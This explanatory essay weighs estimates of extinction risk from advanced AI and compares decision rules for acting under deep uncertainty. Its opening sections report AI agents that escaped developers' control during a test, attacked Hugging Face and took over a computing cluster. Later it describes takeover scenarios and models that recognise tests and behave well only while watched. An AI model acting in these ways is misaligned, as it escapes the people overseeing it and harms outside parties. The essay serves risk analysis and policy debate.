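Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the theory justifies near-certainty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose a system's aims precisely. In their view, a system far more capable than people would then use the world's resources for aims that leave no room for humans, and nobody could stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from their institute, says more mildly that the present course has an "unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to human extinction. The two claims may differ partly because the book is about what happens if somebody builds such a system, while the report is about where current development leads.

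The July attack supports the first part of their argument. Developers plainly did not get the behaviour they intended, and the Associated Press headlined its report *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment*. The attack is more mixed evidence that nobody could stop a misaligned system, because people did regain control but were slow to notice that they had lost it. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents had gained control of one of its computing clusters.

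Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes their explanation that this "is not to understate its impact" but to reject both hopeful and frightening visions that treat AI like a separate species. Their position depends on the claim, summarised in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it, so companies, users and governments have many chances to intervene.

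The July attack counts somewhat against this, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. But then the chances to intervene begin earlier than the word usually implies, inside a company where outsiders can't see what is happening. The remedies for this attack, however, such as better isolation and faster alarms, are the kind of ordinary engineering that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

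*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects the idea that people can set apart a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its reply is persuasive on this point, because every risk from an unbuilt technology is speculative until somebody builds it. Under a rule that gave such risks low priority, Compton would have set aside Teller's question about the atmosphere, which physicists answered only because they took it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reasonably ask that a speculative risk come with a mechanism that others can check.

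The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence produced with over 100 experts, took a position between these two. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The review appeared in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

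The two sides' priors are too far apart for evidence this weak to bring them together. They also disagree about the likelihood ratio, since someone who thinks complex software tends to fail in strange ways would expect such failures whether or not the danger is real.

### Whether an AI system could kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation studied whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

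RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

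Engineered diseases were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Vermeer thinks near-total lethality is probably achievable, but isolated communities would remain, and an attacker would have to find and kill them by other means. The RAND report's wording seems more cautious. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers say they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

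The closest thing to a counterexample was climate change caused by greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide would not do. People make more than that mass of plastic each year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though its researchers were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

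Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Precursors have shown some capacity to deceive. None could keep power stations and data centres working without human help, so for now any system that killed everyone would soon stop working.

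The study does not put an upper limit on the risk the way LA-602 did for burning air. Vermeer's team examined only three methods. One looked physically sufficient, and they could not rule out another. They also found that an attacker might combine methods, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Their results are a good reason to estimate a much lower probability for extinction than for catastrophe, but they don't show how much lower.

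*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI system need not kill everyone to take control. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people out of a population of 9 million, or about 0.01%. The reply argues that once in control, an AI system could take any length of time to kill everyone else. The point about control is sound, and the example shows how few deaths a takeover might require. But the Dutch population survived the occupation, so the example doesn't show that a takeover would lead to extinction. For that, the system would also have to have killing people as a goal or act without regard for what keeps them alive.

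The early theorists feared that machines would be indifferent to people. Minsky's theorem-proving machine causes extinction as a side effect of using the Earth for something else. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the attacks they studied. But machines could cause extinction unintentionally by building on most of the planet's land or heating the planet with industrial waste. This would require far more capable machines than a deliberate attack with existing tools, and neither RAND nor its critics worked out how likely it would be.

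### From today's agents to a far more capable system

Sagan's group had to make a similar extrapolation from volcanic eruptions to nuclear war, but they had equations for how particles block sunlight, which apply to a little dust or a lot of smoke. Nobody has comparable equations for how an AI system's aims change as it becomes more capable.

A more capable system may understand better what its designers meant and have less need to cheat, or it may be better at recognising tests and behave well only during them. Bengio and colleagues noted that models had already become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Either way, researchers would see less misbehaviour in future tests, so an improvement in test results would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true when developers train a system not to do what they caught it doing, because the training may have removed the aim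 behind the behaviour or only taught the system to hide it.

Even complete knowledge of the precursors would leave a wide range. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a far more capable system will behave like today's agents when it has an opportunity to seize power. If it doesn't resemble them, they put the chance that it will try at 20%. If researchers somehow proved that today's agents would always try, the estimate for the future system would be

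0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

or 60%. If they proved that today's agents would never try, it would be 10%. More tests of the same agents can't take the estimate outside those limits. To do that, somebody would need a better reason to think that behaviour does or doesn't carry over to more capable systems, and until such a system exists, part of that reason has to come from theory.

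## Stating an unreliable probability and acting on it

Estimates of extinction risk from advanced AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and the behaviour of today's agents has done little to narrow that range. Governments and companies still have to decide what to allow. Waiting for a better estimate is one option, and it has drawbacks and risks like the others.

### Whether to give a number at all

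Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on such numbers. They say a probability can be justified to a sceptic by past cases, a reliable theory or the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI, and nobody has a theory of it as solid as the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it looked like zero on the published graph.

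Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the 1% minimum changes only about one forecast in 100. A minimum of ε worsens that forecaster's Brier score by about ε² on each question it affects, or about ε³ on average. For ε = 0.01, the average difference is about one millionth, which would take around a trillion questions to distinguish from luck.

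The trillion overstates the difficulty, because a tester can choose the questions. Out of 1,000 rare events whose true probabilities average 0.5%, about five should happen, while the second forecaster's answers imply at least ten. A test would usually detect that difference. But telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take far more rare events, and skill at forecasting them might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

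Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not restrict people on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Stopping companies from publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download, for example, takes something away from the companies and their users. Putting a number on such a belief can make it look better supported than it is. People also interpret the same probability differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

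The argument about legitimacy also applies to the companies building the technology. A company that takes a 1% risk of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who may reject its reasons for taking it, so a government that does nothing is not neutral.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, Aryeh Englander asked whether the uncertainty applies to their own position too. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also asked why policies shouldn't have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that people who want to limit others'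 freedom carry the burden of proof, but that gives no reason to think the risk is low.

### The number hidden in a refusal

Defenders of numbers reply that a decision can imply a probability even when nobody states one. Chappell (2024), in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, says that people who refuse to quantify are often counting somebody's interests as zero without admitting it. He was writing about donations to a shrimp charity, but the reasoning applies to disasters too. Suppose a city declines to spend $1 million on a barrier that would prevent $100 million of damage in a flood. If money is its only concern, the city is acting as if the chance of the flood were below 1%.

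But the decision shows only that the city puts the chance below 1%, which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion. The city can defend its choice without picking a number, as long as it can argue that the chance is below that limit. Dividing a budget among several dangers is harder, because someone has to compare them. Beard and colleagues think that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require numbers.

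Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events more generally in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that "very unlikely" could describe a human landing on Pluto by 2050 or one landing in the Andromeda galaxy, and that a space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. A fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know what the figure is based on can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this defence and largely agree with it, but they object to using these particular estimates of extinction risk in policy.

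Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a newer essay, is more critical. Alexander had joked that anyone with a philosophical objection to the word "probabilities" could call his figures "shmrobabilities", provided they treated them just like probabilities. The essay argues that people can't defend a number as casual shorthand and then multiply it by the value of the future as if it were a serious input. Its test is whether evidence from the world could correct the number. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt estimated from parish records that 36 in 100 children died before the age of six, and if he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. No event short of the catastrophe would show a similar mistake in an estimate of extinction risk.

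Cosmos Institute would prefer institutions to fund several approaches, set limits on observable harms, and begin with the cheapest reversible measures. This is good advice, but someone still has to decide how much to spend and where to set the limits, and a person who puts the risk at 10% will choose differently from one who puts it at one in a billion. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the numbers more modestly, as a quick way for two people to find out what they disagree about. Someone at an AI company who says "under 1%" probably disputes the danger, while a colleague who says "80%" is more likely to disagree about what to do.

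*unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* accepts Bayesian reasoning but doubts that it leads to a single figure. Each new observation of an asteroid's orbit is evidence about the chance of an impact, so people with different priors end up with similar estimates. Theories of AI risk disagree about the mechanism, and each can account for what has happened so far. If they account for it equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and nobody's estimate changes. A commenter objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still work out from physics what a giant one would do to their planet. The author agreed, but replied that the aliens would know the mechanism, which is in dispute for AI.

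The essay is probably wrong that the ratio always stays near 1, since rival theories make some different predictions about how AI agents behave. But it helps explain why estimates have moved so little. It also allows for numerical estimates, because it holds that evidence can limit the probability to a range.

### Ranges and levels of confidence

An imprecise probability is a credence stated as a range. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a problem that shows why people might want to use one. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. To win a prize, most people would rather bet on red than on black. However, most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which they know covers 60 balls, than on "red or yellow".

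No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and therefore that black is more likely than red. A range fits easily. Red has a probability of 1/3, and black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability will take red, at 1/3 against 0, and then black or yellow, at 2/3 against 1/3. Many people keep to these choices even after seeing the contradiction, so they don't treat ignorance as just another way of arriving at even odds.

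The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010 that such caution can make people turn down a certain gain. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain tomorrow anywhere from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. At the least favourable end of the range, the first bet has an expected loss of $5 and the second an expected loss of $7.50, so someone who judges each bet by its worst case refuses both. Taking both would have earned $5 whatever the weather. Anyone with a single probability for rain would have accepted at least one of them. Defenders of ranges can answer that people should consider the two bets together, but a government that reviews projects years apart may not know what the next one will be.

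A range also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors report this separately. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence, not a probability. An estimate of extinction risk could likewise put the chance that a device, if built, kills everyone by 2100 at 0.1 to 10%, with low confidence because the range comes from one untested model.

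The IPCC's likelihood terms are too coarse for extinction risk, since "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a trillion. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whose work on confidence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, argue that analysts should also say how much their estimate might change with new information. This matters a great deal when one option is to wait and run tests.

Even a careful range is of little use to a decision-maker if it leaves out what people will do. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid ending humanity. The probability is lower if people would deflect the asteroid, but a government that stopped preparing because of the low probability would raise the probability again. A decision-maker therefore needs a probability for each option.

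### One project, three rules

Suppose a government has to decide on a project that brings a benefit of 1. The project also has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, which would cost 100. The government's experts agree only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. It can proceed now, abandon the project, or delay it for tests. Delay costs 0.2, and the tests let engineers find and fix nine in ten of the faults that would lead to catastrophe. The expected values are

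proceed: 1 − 100p

delay: 0.8 − 10p

abandon: 0

| | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.9 | 0 | −9 | −9 | 9 |
| Delay | 0.79 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Someone who maximises expected value picks the option with the highest figure for a given p. Proceeding is best when p is below about 0.22%, because the chance of a catastrophe is then too small to justify testing. Delay is best from there up to 8%, and above 8% even the tested project is too dangerous. The rule requires a single value of p, but not a very exact one. If every value between 0.1% and 10% is equally likely, the average is about 5%. If p is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, the average is about 2%. Delay is the best choice in both cases.

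A government that follows maximin picks the option whose lowest value is highest. For proceeding and delay, the lowest value comes at p = 10%, so the government abandons the project. Probabilities below 10% don't affect its choice. If the experts could lower the top of the range from 10% to 7%, delay would be worth at least 0.1 and the government would choose it. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin suitable only in special circumstances, such as when people care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. Giving up 0.9 is much harder if the project is a cure for a common disease than if it is a luxury.

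A cruder version of maximin ignores probabilities and compares the worst possible outcome of each option. The worst outcome is −99 if the government proceeds, and −99.2 if it delays and the tests miss the fault. Under this version, the government should still abandon the project, but delay ranks below proceeding, even though delay makes the catastrophe ten times less likely.

Regret is the gap between an option's value and the best value available at the same p. Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Proceeding could leave it 9 worse off than abandoning, and abandoning could leave it 0.9 worse off than proceeding. Delay is never more than 0.2 worse than the best option, so the government chooses delay. Unlike maximin, this rule counts missed benefits as well as losses.

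Minimax regret has the odd feature, though, that adding an option the government rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth option, a defence against other people's versions of the device, which is worth 20p − 1. If p is 10%, the defence would be worth 1, so the largest regret rises to 1.2 for delay and to 1 for abandoning. The defence itself has a largest regret of 1.88, so the government rejects it, but now chooses abandoning instead of delay.

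The example also shows the problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible. When p is zero, delaying for the tests is worth 0.8 and proceeding is worth 1, so the tests fail the criterion even though they are the best choice over most of the range. Almost any precaution with a drawback would fail it, unless the precaution had some other benefit.

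### Weak and strong precaution

Many laws and treaties use a precautionary principle in place of a formal decision rule. In the weak form, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This permits the government in the example to delay its project but doesn't require a delay. A strong form prohibits a potentially dangerous activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The government would have to abandon the project unless tests could show that it was safe.

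The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions forbid the measures they require. Closing nuclear power stations may lead people to burn more coal, and keeping a new drug off the market may leave patients to die of a disease it could have treated. A rule against every activity that might cause serious harm would therefore also forbid closing the stations and withholding the drug. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

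Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein's objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A usable version of the principle has to state how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed and what people should do about it. Steel also requires consistency, meaning that the same standard of harm and evidence must not rule out the recommended measure. Among the measures that pass, people should prefer the least burdensome. Sunstein's objection works against a version that counts any imaginable harm, but not against one that requires a credible mechanism.

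Steel's version works well for mirror bacteria. Biologists have described a credible way that making them could lead to catastrophe, and nobody has described a comparable one for not making them, so the principle doesn't rule out the agreement not to make them. It is harder to apply to advanced AI. If a halt in careful countries would leave the work to careless ones, as some opponents of a halt fear, then halting and continuing might both have a credible route to catastrophe. If the principle rules out both, it gives no answer, and people would still have to compare the two probabilities.

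### Robust decision-making, step by step

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed another approach, robust decision-making, at RAND for problems of deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) starts with a plan and looks for the conditions under which it fails, instead of first seeking agreement on a forecast. The government in the example could apply robust decision-making as follows.

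1. List the options, the aims, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects them. Here, the experts might also doubt that the tests catch nine faults in ten. If they catch a share d, delay is worth 0.8 − 100p(1 − d).
2. Calculate how each option does in a large number of futures, each with its own combination of values. One might have p at 0.5% and d at 60%, another p at 8% and d at 95%.
3. Pick out an option that does reasonably well in most of them, often by comparing regrets. Delay is the obvious candidate.
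4. Search for what the futures in which it fails have in common. If the tests catch only half the faults, delay is worse than abandoning whenever p is above 1.6%. If they catch at least 92%, delay is never worse than abandoning anywhere in the range.
5. Change the plan to deal with that weakness, and repeat the analysis. The government could have somebody plant known faults, see how many the testers find, and abandon the project if they find fewer than 92%.

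The analysis replaces the question of p's true value, which nobody could answer, with one that people can investigate. The answer won't be perfect, since planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Lempert and his colleagues tried the method on a much larger problem, how the world economy could grow for a century without ruining the environment. Fixed policies did badly in some futures, so the researchers looked at policies that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they became too expensive to meet.

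The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right futures. It can also reintroduce probabilities without anyone noticing. A plan that fails in 5% of the simulated futures does not have a 5% chance of failing, because the analyst decided how many futures of each kind to include. And a plan that does well in most futures may not be good enough if everyone dies in the rest.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

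All the results for the project depend on setting the loss at 100. If the loss were a million, abandoning would be best whenever p exceeded 8 in a million, so a government that maximised expected value would abandon the project at any probability in the experts' range. Counting future people makes the loss larger still, as it did in Kent's standard for colliders. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They worry that anyone who reasons this way will always have to treat extinction risk as everybody's top priority.

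The philosopher David Thorstad quotes an example from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The blogger started from an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people and gave it a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people. Lowering the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10²⁰ would then add 10²⁸ expected lives, far more than anyone could save today. Thorstad also quotes Chappell's argument that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like.

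Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes. His example is one in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. Nobody should change their plans because of this story, since there is no evidence for it. There are so many incompatible stories about the distant future that most of them must have tiny probabilities. The case for giving priority to the far future often relies on one story, in which the risk of extinction is high now, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad thinks people who give this story a 1% chance need to argue for that probability.

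Chappell answered in the comments that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He thought Thorstad was himself overconfident, for instance in seeming to rule out settlement of other star systems within 2,000 years. Chappell said that treating one side's priors as the default until the other side produced an extensive argument would unfairly favor the first side. Both have a point. A small probability needs reasons just as a large one does, and raising the stakes can't settle the disagreement about priors.

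One way to limit the problem is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, while Bradley Monton has since proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that a reasonable threshold would not rule out work on AI risk. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive is not usually considered fanatical, though the risk of death is only about 1 in a million.

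Thorstad answers that the probabilities shrink quickly when a case needs several unlikely claims to be true. If eight independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold. But people can get a risk under a threshold by dividing it into pieces. If a thousand projects each carry a risk just under 1 in a million, their combined risk is almost 1 in 1,000.

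The objection that tiny probabilities dominate every choice applies to only some arguments about extinction. A 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people or the settlement of other stars. A government that believed the 1% figure would not need Pascalian reasoning to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a figure would have drastic implications, which is why they attack the evidence for it.

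### Critics, staged tests and stopping rules

A red team, like the team of critics that Kent recommended, is a useful precaution whichever decision rule people follow. It is most useful when it reports before the decision and the people running the project don't choose its members or control what it publishes. CERN's 2008 safety review fell short of this because it was written mostly by CERN staff.

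Independent replication catches a different kind of mistake, but only if the second team chooses its own inputs. A team that reuses the same figures checks only the arithmetic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's dispute with Fouchier over laboratory influenza showed how much the choice of inputs can matter.

Staged tests begin small and move on only after good results. Suppose that each test has a 30% chance of revealing a real danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that seven in a row miss it is

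0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

so together they catch about nine dangers in ten, as in the example. If all seven share a blind spot, the last six add nothing. Staging also fails if the danger appears only at full scale, or if the first success is already too dangerous, as it might be with mirror bacteria.

People should decide in advance which results will make them stop. Once a team has spent years on a project, it can nearly always find a harmless explanation for a bad result, and a deadline makes this more tempting, as the Potsdam meeting might have for the Trinity test. A stopping rule needs a measurement, a limit and a named person with the power to halt the work. Setting it early also helps people who disagree about the risk, because they can agree on what would count as a warning before they know whose view the results will support. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* similarly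 recommends that rival camps agree on precursors they would both interpret the same way.

Stopping rules lead to false alarms. Suppose the risk is 1%, and the tests raise an alarm for 90% of real dangers and 5% of safe projects. After an alarm, the probability of danger is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

or 15%, so about 85% of alarms would be false. Engineers who see many false alarms may come to ignore them. But in the example, a probability of 15% is well above the 8% at which abandoning the project becomes the best choice, so stopping would usually be right even though the alarm was probably false.

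### Who should decide

The example treats the loss of 100 as given, but no experiment can measure how bad extinction would be compared with the benefits of a project. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers who study existential risk have settled such questions in a way few other people would. They say the field's most influential writers follow a "techno-utopian approach", in which the future matters chiefly because advanced technology could create enormous numbers of happy people or digital successors. On the field's original definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

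Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Most of the research takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate support from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong, but they worry that a small group with unusual values might recommend measures that do great harm in the name of preventing a catastrophe. They call this danger response risk. They want researchers to separate the study of how people could die out from the ethics of extinction, and they want a much wider range of people to deliberate on which risks are worth taking.

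A vote is a poor way to estimate the probability of extinction, because the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Citizens are much better placed to say how much they would give up to avoid a catastrophe, and what chance of one they would accept for a given benefit. Estimating the probability also involves value judgements, since experts must decide how much evidence is enough. But if experts publish their range of estimates and show which choice follows from each way of valuing the loss, other people can at least see which part of the decision the science doesn't settle.

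Experts with a stake in a project shouldn't have the final word on its risks, and neither should a single government. Compton and his colleagues worked in wartime secrecy when they weighed the risk of burning the atmosphere, so the rest of the world had no say. Today a parliament could hold a public debate before approving a dangerous experiment, but most of the people at risk would live in other countries and couldn't vote in its elections.
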